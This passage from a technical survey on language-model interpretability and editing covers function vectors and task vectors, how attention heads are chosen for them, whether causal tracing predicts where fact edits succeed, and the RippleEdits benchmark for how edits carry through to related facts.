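| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

Adding the plain average of the residual stream to GPT-J, as in the first experiment, raised accuracy to only 9.5% on zero-shot prompts but to 79.5% on shuffled prompts. Selecting attention heads therefore matters most when the prompt has no examples. On 34 further tasks, function vectors raised zero-shot accuracy to 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

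These percentages count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. Suppose a model can answer 80 out of 100 queries with examples, and 46 of those 80 with the function vector. Its score is 46/80, or 57.5%, rather than 46%. The score measures how much of the model's in-context ability the vector recovers. When Todd and colleagues included the other queries, accuracy fell only slightly, and only on a few tasks. More fundamentally, the method can't be used for a task the model can't do from examples, because it averages over prompts the model answers correctly.

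Accuracy also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In one set of tests on GPT-J, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 83.2% for capitals but 19.7% for past tenses. Answers longer than one token counted as correct if the first token was right.

### More than a list of likely answers

A vector could raise accuracy at naming capitals just by making the names of capital cities more likely, without making the model look up the right one. Some evidence fits this explanation. When Todd and colleagues passed GPT-J's capitals vector directly through the model's output layer, the highest-scoring words were "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris".

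To test whether a function vector works only by favouring certain words, researchers used optimization to build new vectors that favoured the same words by the same amounts. For antonyms, the original vector reached 48.2%, a vector that matched its top 100 words reached 4.8%, and one that matched the entire vocabulary reached 39.6%. For capitals, the original reached 83.2%, the top-100 match 58.1%, and the full-vocabulary match 29.0%. Matching only the top words reproduced more of the effect for capitals than for antonyms. Favouring the right words therefore explains part of the effect, but a function vector also contains something else.

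Antonyms also allow a short proof that the vector can't work by simply shifting one word's representation to another's. If adding v to the vector for "big" gave "small", and adding it to "small" gave "big", then

$$w_{\text{big}} + v = w_{\text{small}}, \qquad w_{\text{small}} + v = w_{\text{big}}$$

Adding the two equations gives 2v = 0, so v would be zero and the two words would have the same representation. Yet one function vector makes GPT-J produce antonyms in both directions. The later layers must therefore process the vector differently depending on the word.

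In a small enough model, the vector may determine only what kind of answer the model gives. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, built a similar vector for capitals in GPT-2 small. With the vector, the model named a capital city for all 120 test queries but named the correct one only once. With examples in the prompt, it got 54% right.

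### Replacing a state instead of adding a vector

Hendel and colleagues take the whole residual stream at one token instead of selecting heads. Their prompts contain examples such as "Apple → Red", then a dummy query such as "Plum" and a final arrow. They save the residual stream at that final arrow after some layer L as the in-context task vector θ. They then run the model on just the real query and an arrow, and replace the residual stream at the arrow in layer L with θ.

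Because θ is taken from a run with a dummy query, it can't contain the answer to the real one. The second run leaves out the examples, so the model can get information about the task only from θ. Across 18 tasks, seven models with between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples. Without θ or examples, they reached only 10–20%. With θ, GPT-J named 72% of capitals correctly, compared with 80% with examples, but it converted only 46% of letters to lower case, compared with 100% with examples.

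The two interventions differ in what they leave at the token:

$$\text{Todd: } h \leftarrow h + v_t \qquad\qquad \text{Hendel: } h \leftarrow \theta$$

Adding a vector keeps what the model has already computed at that position, while replacement discards it, though attention in later layers can still read the query from its own token. An added vector can also be scaled to adjust the strength of the edit, which replacement doesn't allow. θ contains everything that was at the arrow, including any traces of "Plum", whereas a function vector contains only what the chosen heads wrote.

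The 9.5% that Todd and colleagues got from the plain layer average may be low because of how they applied it. They added a whole residual-stream state to another one, which roughly doubles whatever the two have in common and may have disrupted the model. Hendel and colleagues replaced the state in the same model and recovered most of its in-context accuracy, although on other tasks and prompts. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that a whole state carries the task poorly.

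Hendel and colleagues also found that an injected vector θ can override the examples in a prompt. They gave the model examples of one task and injected the vector for another. When the examples turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

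Function vectors look less effective on newer models and different tasks. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) compared several methods on eight classification benchmarks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, and the one-off time to extract the vector from Llama 3.1 8B.

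| Method | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B | Extraction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 59.2 | 63.5 | none |
| Function vector | 60.0 | 66.8 | 199 s |
| In-context task vector | 69.4 | 70.8 | 28 s |
| Linear Task Vector | 79.5 | 75.5 | 43 s |
| 30 examples in the prompt | 83.0 | 82.7 | none |

The gains are smaller than those of Todd and colleagues partly because the models only had to choose between given labels, so they started from 63.5% instead of 5.5%. Even so, function vectors recovered only about a sixth of the gain from examples in Llama 3.1 8B, and less than that in Llama 2 13B. The type of task may also matter. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* found that function vectors did better on tasks that need precision, while another kind of steering vector did better at shifting a model's general behaviour.

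The Linear Task Vector is the method Kwon and colleagues propose. They run the model on 256 unlabelled queries, with and without examples, and fit a matrix W that predicts how the examples change the final layer's output:

$$W^\star = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - WH \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The columns of H are the final states without examples, the columns of Y are the changes the examples make, and λ keeps the entries of W small. For a new query with final state h, the method adds Wh to h. This vector differs for each query and no later layers act on it, so the method is closer to correcting the model's output than to switching on a task inside it. A query takes 0.023 seconds, compared with 0.224 seconds with 30 examples in the prompt.

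### Layer, strength and token position

Todd and colleagues add the vector at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX and 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. They chose layers about a third of the way through each model because this worked well in practice, and adding the vector in late layers has almost no effect. Hendel and colleagues try every layer on a separate set of queries and keep the best. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all their models, despite the differences in size.

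A function vector sums the outputs of heads in several layers and is inserted at a single layer. This works because every layer adds to the same residual stream, but it lowers accuracy. On Gemma 2 2B, Adler and colleagues found an average accuracy of 44.2% with the single sum and 57.0% when they added each head's vector at that head's own layer.

Todd and colleagues add the vector at its original length, while others tune its strength. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) tries different layers and strengths together, and Adler and colleagues double the vectors in GPT-J and multiply them by ten when adding them head by head in Gemma 2 2B. A vector that works only at many times its original length may be pushing the model into states it never normally reaches, so the strength is worth reporting along with the accuracy.

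Editors usually add the vector at the last token of the prompt, where the heads' outputs came from and where the model makes its prediction. For longer answers, Todd and colleagues also add it at each token the model generates. This keeps the task switched on, and with the English-French vector GPT-J sometimes translated the whole sentence after translating the word it had been asked about. To get only one word translated, an editor can stop adding the vector once the model has produced the translation.

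Researchers have also varied how many prompts and tokens they use to build a vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* extracts a vector from a single prompt to see what each example contributes. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that an in-context task vector is a linear combination of the examples in its prompt. It also cites work that improved these vectors by combining states from several layers and arrow tokens.

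### Combining vectors

If function vectors represent tasks separately enough, it should be possible to build a vector for a new task out of existing ones. Todd and colleagues tried this on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and naming the capital of the first item, then combined them to name the capital of the last:

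$$v_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

The difference between the two "first" vectors should leave only the change from copying a country to naming its capital. Adding this difference to the "last-copy" vector should make the model answer "Paris". The table compares this composed vector in GPT-J with ten examples of the combined task and with a function vector extracted from such examples. Accuracies are percentages of all queries, including those the model could not answer with examples.

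| Operation on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give its first letter, capitalized | 75 | 76 | 95 |
| Name the country's capital | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Name the product's company | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| Capitalize | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Plural | 90 | 28 | 29 |
| Antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| Translate into French | 45 | 16 | 6 |

The composed vector did better than the examples on three tasks, nearly doubling accuracy on capitals. But it failed on most past tenses and plurals, which the model handled well with examples. The addition can't be the whole problem there, because the vector extracted directly from the combined task did no better. The composed vector did worse than the extracted one only on translation. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when choosing an item and transforming it rely on separate mechanisms.

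Combining vectors has also worked in models that process images. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for spatial relations such as "above" and "left of" from two such models, OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL. Combining these vectors let the models solve analogy problems involving relations that had no vector of their own. The researchers also trained the vectors further with the models' weights fixed, and the trained vectors did better than examples in the prompt. On some of the tests, though, examples in the prompt worked poorly. Qwen3-VL got only 26.8% right on the synthetic images when given four examples.

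### Newer ways to choose the heads

Scoring every head on every shuffled prompt is slow, and Adler and colleagues found a much cheaper way to rank them in September 2026. They first estimate what each head typically adds at a colon in ordinary web text. They then run the model on task prompts that end in a colon and subtract this typical output from the head's average:

$$r_{\ell j} = \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} - \hat a_{\ell j}$$

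The heads with the longest difference vectors r rank highest. This ranking needs one run per task prompt and no shuffled prompts, whereas the method of Todd and colleagues needs 448 runs per shuffled prompt in GPT-J. Subtracting the typical output matters because some heads have large outputs whatever the task. When Adler and colleagues ranked heads in Gemma 2 2B by the length of their average output alone, the resulting vector for capitals produced no correct answers.

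On GPT-J, the ranking that takes less compute worked as well as the original. Both reached about 85% on antonyms, 76% on capitals and 97 to 100% on past tenses, though they shared only four to seven of their ten heads. Ten random heads reached at most 1%. Since fairly different sets of ten heads work equally well, there is reason to be cautious about calling any one set the place where GPT-J represents a task.

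The choice of heads greatly affected zero-shot accuracy on Gemma 2 2B. The table gives this accuracy in per cent for both ways of choosing heads, and for vectors built from either the heads' average outputs or the differences r.

| Task | Indirect effect, averages | Indirect effect, differences | Mean-field, averages | Mean-field, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57 | 82 | 79 | 76 |
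| Capital | 91 | 91 | 1 | 1 |
| Past tense | 47 | 87 | 96 | 93 |
| Language of a country | 27 | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| Currency of a country | 7 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| English to French | 0 | 10 | 38 | 26 |

Neither ranking is reliably better. The two share only two or three heads out of ten, and the mean-field ranking picks heads from earlier layers. On every task, choosing the heads by one method and building the vector by the other gave the best accuracy or tied for it. Someone editing a model like Gemma would have to try several combinations and compare them on held-out queries.

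Adler and colleagues point out that the indirect effect gives a noisier ranking of heads when the model can often guess the answer despite the shuffled labels, because a head then has less room to raise the answer's probability. In Gemma, the right antonym had an average probability of 0.35 on shuffled prompts, so no head could score above 0.65 on average. For translation, the right answer's average probability was 0.04. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) scores heads on prompts without examples instead of shuffled ones, and finds high-scoring heads from the middle to the late layers of GPT-J and Qwen3-4B.

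An attention head can also suppress the right answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three small Pythia models, focusing on heads that respond to the labels in a prompt's examples. The models had to infer a rule, such as labelling a pair of numbers A if their sum is above 7 and B otherwise. Wang calls the heads that supported the right label writers and those that suppressed it cancellers. Switching off the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%. Accuracy there started barely above chance, so the effect may differ on tasks a model does well.

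Todd and colleagues keep only the heads with the highest positive scores, which should exclude heads that suppress the answer on most tasks. The mean-field ranking could include those heads because it ranks by the length of a vector, which has no sign. The same head can also play different roles in different tasks. In the smallest Pythia model, a group of cancellers from one of the rule tasks supported the right answer on antonyms. A score averaged over many tasks could therefore miss a head that matters a lot for one of them. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing their ten heads separately for each relation.

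Instead of choosing heads at all, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, give every head a weight and learn the weights by gradient descent. They build a separate vector for each layer from that layer's heads:

$$v_\ell^{\,t} = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\,\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

In GPT-J this means learning 448 numbers while the model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts each ω to make the right answers more likely on shuffled prompts. A head that contributes little can get a weight near zero, and one that suppresses the answer can get a negative weight. Saglam and colleagues report better results than function vectors on language tasks, but their method needs training and a set of correct answers for each task.

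Another way to rank heads is by how similar their outputs are across prompts that express the same concept. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that the top 20 heads by this measure had almost no overlap with the top 20 by indirect effect, although both sets were in similar layers. So a head whose output consistently reflects the task may not be one that makes the model perform it.

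## Checking whether the located site is the right place to edit

ROME and the function-vector method both use causal tests to choose components. This assumes that a component identified by such a test is also a good place to make the change. Researchers can check this assumption by making the same edit at many sites and seeing whether it works best at the site the test identified.

### Tracing and edit success, fact by fact

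The tracing results behind ROME are averages, and the results for individual facts differ widely. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6 by default, but for many of these facts the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at layer 6 should work less well for those facts.

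For each fact, they compared two numbers at the same layer. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back when they restore the feed-forward outputs around that layer:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The rewrite score is the probability an edit adds to the new answer, as a share of the most it could add:

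$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability of the new answer from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95. Hase and colleagues ran ROME on every fact at layer 6 and at eight other layers between 1 and 28.

At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

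These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. ROME's rewrite score averaged above 96% at every layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failures at layer 28. The score on reworded prompts is a better test because the layer explains only 27.9% of its variance. Adding the tracing effect raised that to just 30.3%, so the weak link between tracing and edit success can't be due only to scores near the ceiling.

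The result also held on zsRE, on GPT-2 XL, and with MEMIT or fine-tuning in place of ROME. Hase and colleagues checked whether this was because facts are spread so widely that an edit to any layer would touch part of them. They looked separately at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing was no more useful for those.

They also tried other kinds of edit, in case tracing suited one of them better. When they erased facts, the tracing effect added at most 0.3 percentage points to the variance explained by the layer, even though erasure seems the most likely edit to benefit, since one would expect to have to find a fact before removing it. The largest gain was only 3.2 points, for an artificial edit they call fact forcing, which closely imitates tracing by training the model to give the right answer even when noise hides the subject.

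### How an edit can work away from the fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. If the edit promotes "Paris" strongly enough, the model may output it even if other layers still add information about Seattle. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They don't test this, and they note a difficulty with it. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

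On this account, tracing shows where the model carries information about the fact, while editing requires a place where a change can affect the output. Tracing did help to identify which token to edit. It also drew attention to the feed-forward layers, but an edit can be made elsewhere. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), for example, describes how to install a new behaviour in an attention head. Changing only what the head copies isn't enough, because its output is an average over several positions, which dilutes the new content. The edit succeeds if it also changes which positions the head attends to, with a strength suited to that head.

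If edits can work in many places, a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stores something. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested this with truthfulness, which is closer to a behaviour than to a fact. The paper picked 24 attention heads at random and searched for the best possible edit to each one alone. Edits to five of the heads each produced the target behaviour almost optimally. None of the five stood out in how well a classifier could predict truthfulness from its output, and they can't all be the one place where the model represents truthfulness.

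### Choosing a layer in practice

Tracing a single fact before editing it is also unreliable because the layer it identifies depends on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. All three prompts lead to "Paris", but ROME has to choose one layer to edit.

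It may be better to find one good layer for the whole model. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts share the same best layer, which is consistent with the large effect of layer choice in GPT-J. The paper proposes estimating that layer from gradients, which avoids repeating the edits at every layer.

Tracing sometimes predicts where edits work when results are averaged over many facts. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They edited four layers at a time, at different depths in each model, and compared the edits' success with the average tracing effect in the same layers. The two had a rank correlation of 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but matched much less closely in another, Dream. This is compatible with the GPT-J result, because Park and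 Jo compared layers after averaging over facts, whereas Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts success for a particular fact. Park and Jo still chose their layers by measuring edit success directly.

The choice of layers can also make little difference on standard tests and more on harder ones. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers of Gemma 3. Edit success was 95.2% with the traced layers and 94.8% with the last three, and generalization was 93.3% and 93.1%. On a harder test of generalization, the traced layers scored 75.0%, compared with 70.9% for the last three.

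### Lookup layers and sturdier edits

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that tracing is a poor guide but argue that a better kind of localization helps. Tracing scores a component by its effect on the final answer. They suspected that this favours components that extract a fact and put it into words, and that editing them would leave the fact available to other prompts. They looked instead for the layers that retrieve the fact.

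One of their datasets lists 1,567 athletes and the sport each plays. The researchers trained classifiers to read the sport from the model's activations after each layer, and selected the feed-forward layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only these lookup layers to change the sport the model gives for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights at sites chosen by tracing and, separately, the whole model. They did this with Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

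The differences appeared on multiple-choice questions, where models edited at the lookup layers gave the new sport more often than models edited in any other way, by a margin of over 40%. The researchers then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This brought back as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits at traced sites, but only about 20% after edits at the lookup layers. In models edited at traced sites, classifiers could still identify the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

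So the site can affect how thoroughly an edit replaces a fact, and a score on the original prompt wouldn't show this. But these edits were made by fine-tuning, and ROME's computed update might behave differently. The advantage also shrank when the researchers changed every athlete in a sport to golf, and most sites then did about equally well. The retraining test separated the methods only in the experiment with selected athletes, because in the other experiments the old answers came back either too easily or hardly at all.

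### Tracing the relation instead of the subject

Tracing usually corrupts only the subject. *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead corrupted the words that express the relation. Across 1,207 facts, tracing then pointed to higher feed-forward layers and to attention in the middle and upper layers. Some shift is expected, because tracing detects only what the corruption changes.

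Wei and colleagues also edited facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, aiming some edits at the entity and others at the relation. In GPT-J, ROME edits aimed at the relation succeeded on all of the relation tests but only 31% of the entity tests. Edits aimed at the entity succeeded on nearly all of the entity tests and 91% of the relation tests. They conclude that models store entities and relations separately. Edit success is weak evidence for that, because ROME also works at layers where tracing shows little of the fact.

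The tracing result is more useful for comparing facts with tasks, because the relation is the part of a fact most like a task. The larger role of attention here fits with function vectors, which also come from attention heads.

### Removing the heads that carry a task

The scores of function-vector heads show that the heads' outputs can restore a task, but not that the model needs these heads when the labels are correct. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed the heads to test whether the model needs them.

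They compared them with induction heads, which many researchers had considered the main mechanism of in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If "hot cold" appeared earlier in a text, the head would favour "cold" after another "hot". This helps continue a repeated pattern, but copying alone can't produce the antonym of a word that hasn't appeared before.

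The comparison covered twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average over the task data, then measured accuracy on prompts with ten examples. They tested on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the function-vector heads, so the result doesn't depend on choosing heads to suit the test.

The researchers also had to allow for heads that act partly as induction heads and partly as function-vector heads. In seven models, the top 2% of each kind had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was only 5 to 15%. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction as well, so removing induction heads could also remove part of the function-vector mechanism. In the controlled experiment, the researchers spared the top function-vector heads when they removed induction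 heads, and spared the top induction heads when they removed function-vector heads.

With this control, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still cut accuracy substantially, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

Earlier studies often measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. Which heads matter for in-context learning therefore depends on whether the term means using a long context or learning a task from examples.

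The removal test supports the way Todd and colleagues choose heads, because heads whose outputs can restore a task are also needed for it. But passing the test doesn't guarantee that a function vector will work. Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors to prompts with shuffled labels and recovered most of the lost accuracy in most models, but not in Pythia 2.8B, even though that model relies on its function-vector heads. They suggest that its heads may be too small, with 80 dimensions each instead of the 128 usual for a model that size. The heads a model uses to follow a written instruction may also differ from those it uses to learn from examples.

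### Setting a state and pushing an answer

A function vector might put the model into the state it would have reached by reading examples, and later layers then carry out the task as usual. Or it might push those layers towards the desired output in a way the model never uses by itself. Both could produce the same accuracy. Shih, Winnicki and Darve built a task in which the two have different consequences in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026).

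In this task, the model reads a list of moves between eight states. Each state has two visible bits, which the moves flip, and one hidden bit, which depends on the order of the moves. Move a followed by move b gives the same visible bits as b followed by a, but the opposite hidden bit. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the state after every move. They used two sets of rules, based on the mathematical groups Q₈ and D₈.

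They then changed the hidden bit inside the model while leaving the written text alone. At the token for the current hidden bit, in layer 12, the edit is

$$\tilde z = z + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\big)$$

Here z is the residual stream, s is the current state and s̃ is the same state with its hidden bit flipped. μ gives the average residual stream for a state, and Π_U keeps only the part of the difference that lies in 16 directions associated with the hidden bit. Shih and colleagues call this small part of the residual stream a register.

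A model that computes from the edited state s̃ should go to m(s̃) after the next move m, whereas one that still uses the original state s should go to m(s). After the edit, the model's next hidden bit agreed with m(s̃) 80% of the time under the Q₈ rules and 91% under the D₈ rules. After edits of the same rank in random directions, it agreed about 2% of the time.

An edit that simply reversed the next answer would also pass this test, so they added two more:

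- **Changing the next move.** With the edited state held fixed, the model's next state changed to suit the new move. Agreement with the actual move exceeded agreement with the alternative by 57 percentage points for Q₈ and 68 for D₈.
- **Copying a state from another run.** They took an activation from a run that was in state s̃ but went on to a different next hidden bit. The model followed the move in its own prompt 80% of the time for Q₈ and 90% for D₈, instead of reproducing the other run's continuation.

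Together these tests show that the next operation uses the edited value. Agreement was higher in Mistral-7B, at 93% and 94%. The effect also lasted when the model wrote the sequence of states itself. In runs that were correct up to the edit, the model followed the edited branch about 86% of the time at each of the next three states under the D₈ rules. The effect was weaker under Q₈.

The register appeared only in models trained to write down every state. Models trained on the same moves, but only to give the final answer, stayed at chance. The register is therefore a good example of what setting a state looks like, but weak evidence that ordinary models have such convenient registers for their tasks.

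Even here, the mechanism that used the edited state wasn't always compact, although the edit needed only one or two directions. Under the Q₈ rules, cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect, but under D₈ the strongest connection accounted for 24% and a set of four for 69%.

Shih and colleagues also built a function vector for the Q₈ task. With it, the model produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples, not far below the rate for the register edit. But at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the register's directions, so the two edits changed the model in largely different ways despite their similar results.

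### Function vectors and the model's own activations

Ordinary tasks such as translation have no register with a known update rule, so Shih and colleagues used a less demanding test. If a function vector works by restoring the model's natural task state, copying in the activation from a correctly labelled prompt should work too. The vector should also still work when shrunk to the size of the natural difference in activation between a correct and a shuffled prompt.

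They tested Qwen2.5-7B on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B on translating English into Spanish. Each test used 64 new prompts with shuffled labels. They measured how much each edit raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a fixed wrong one. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation at the chosen layer and every later layer with the one from the correct prompt. This made the right answer more likely than the wrong one on all 64 prompts. The table gives the average gain from each edit as a share of the reference gain.

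| Edit at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own activation, all later layers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Model's own activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, chosen strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, same size | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Another task's function vector, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
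| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Copying the model's own activation into one layer had almost no effect. The function vectors achieved 54% and 82% of the reference gain, but they were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the natural length, they also had almost no effect.

These ratios partly reflect the researchers' choice to multiply the vectors by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama, the strengths that worked best in calibration. If the reported lengths include those multipliers, the original vectors were about 5 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 2.6 times as long in Llama. Todd and colleagues add their vectors without enlarging them, so their edits may be less extreme.

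The last four rows test whether the vector's direction matters or only its size. In Llama, only the right function vector had a clear positive effect among these directions. In Qwen, the vector for another task worked at least as well as the right one. An editor who tried only the right vector would have missed this, so it is useful to compare it with other vectors of equal length.

Shih and colleagues then asked whether the model quickly turns the added vector into a task state of its own. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had already formed such a state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. Across fourteen vectors for four tasks, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the model, at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. At those layers, unrelated vectors of the same size could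 also leave a lasting effect, so they found no sign of an early, self-sustaining task state.

In another experiment, they assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels. Let g₀ be the vector's effect on the preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same effect when label 1 is correct. Then

$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}$$

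S measures how far the effect follows the correct answer, and T how far it stays with the same label. A vector that represented "choose the correct answer" would have a positive S. Without the vector, Qwen followed the assignment 93% of the time and Llama 70%. In Qwen, S was −0.315 and T was −1.094, which gives g₀ = −1.41 and g₁ = −0.78, so the vector favoured label 1 under both assignments. In Llama, S was also negative, at −0.250. The negative S values rule out a general signal for the correct answer, though a vector for translation could still represent translation without being one.

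These experiments show that an edit can succeed without restoring the model's own activation at the edited layer, but the model may still have a task state to restore. The transplant and size comparisons cover one task and one layer per model, both chosen because the function vector worked well there. They also change the activation only at the last token, while the model's representation of the task may be spread over several tokens.

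The choice of layer may by itself explain why the transplant failed. Shih and colleagues made their edits at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but the heads that supplied the function vectors are all in later layers. When the researchers copied the last token's activation from a correct prompt, those heads had not yet written to it. Hendel and colleagues had much more success replacing the state at a single layer, but they chose the layer where this worked best and used prompts without shuffled examples. Repeating the transplant at a layer after the function-vector heads would show whether Qwen and Llama have a usable task state there.

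## Checking whether a fact edit carries through to what follows from it

A fact edit can change a model's answer about the edited fact without changing its answers to related questions. Suppose an editor updates a model after the footballer Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. The model should now also place him in Major League Soccer instead of the French league, and in Florida instead of Paris. It should still give his birthplace as Rosario, Argentina. An edit's ripple effects are the changes it causes in related facts, whether wanted or not. Efficacy and paraphrase scores can't detect these effects because they are based only on prompts about the edited fact.

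### Six tests of one edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark with six criteria. The table applies them to the Messi edit.

| Criterion | Example prompt | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | "The players of Inter Miami include" | Messi |
| Compositionality I | "The league of Messi's team is" | Major League Soccer |
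| Compositionality II | "The captain of the 2022 World Cup winners plays for" | Inter Miami |
| Subject aliasing | "Leo Messi plays for" | Inter Miami |
| Preservation | "Besides Inter Miami, Messi plays for" | Argentina |
| Relation specificity | "Messi's birthplace is" | Rosario |

Logical generalization covers facts that follow from a rule about the relation. For example, if Messi plays for a team, that team's players include Messi. Both kinds of compositionality combine the edited fact with another one. In compositionality I, the model starts from the edited fact and then recalls a fact about the new team. In compositionality II, it must identify Messi as the subject of the question before it can use the edit. Preservation applies to relations with several right answers, where adding one shouldn't erase the others.

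The edits and questions come from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples. The abstract gives 5,000 edits, but the three groups in the paper add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent real changes, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Each edit has about 19 to 27 questions on average, all within two steps of the edited fact.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded and questions the model could answer before the edit. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged only 38% to 66% across the criteria. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. Accuracy on logical generalization varied much more. With ROME on GPT-J, it was 53.8% for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject.

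When an edit fails to carry through to a related fact, the model often doesn't give the old answer either. Of 200 wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model edited with ROME, only 20.5% were the old answer, while 45% were something like "unknown" and 34.5% were another wrong object or unrelated text.

They also tried leaving the weights alone and stating the edit in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On the random subjects, this raised LLaMA's average from 48.7% with ROME to 82.5%. Over all three groups, the prompt beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. The models could therefore work out many of the consequences when the prompt stated the new fact, but did so less well from the edited weights. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-3 averaged 77.7% on popular subjects but only 31.0% on logical generalization, where it often declined to answer.

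### Why the scores disagree

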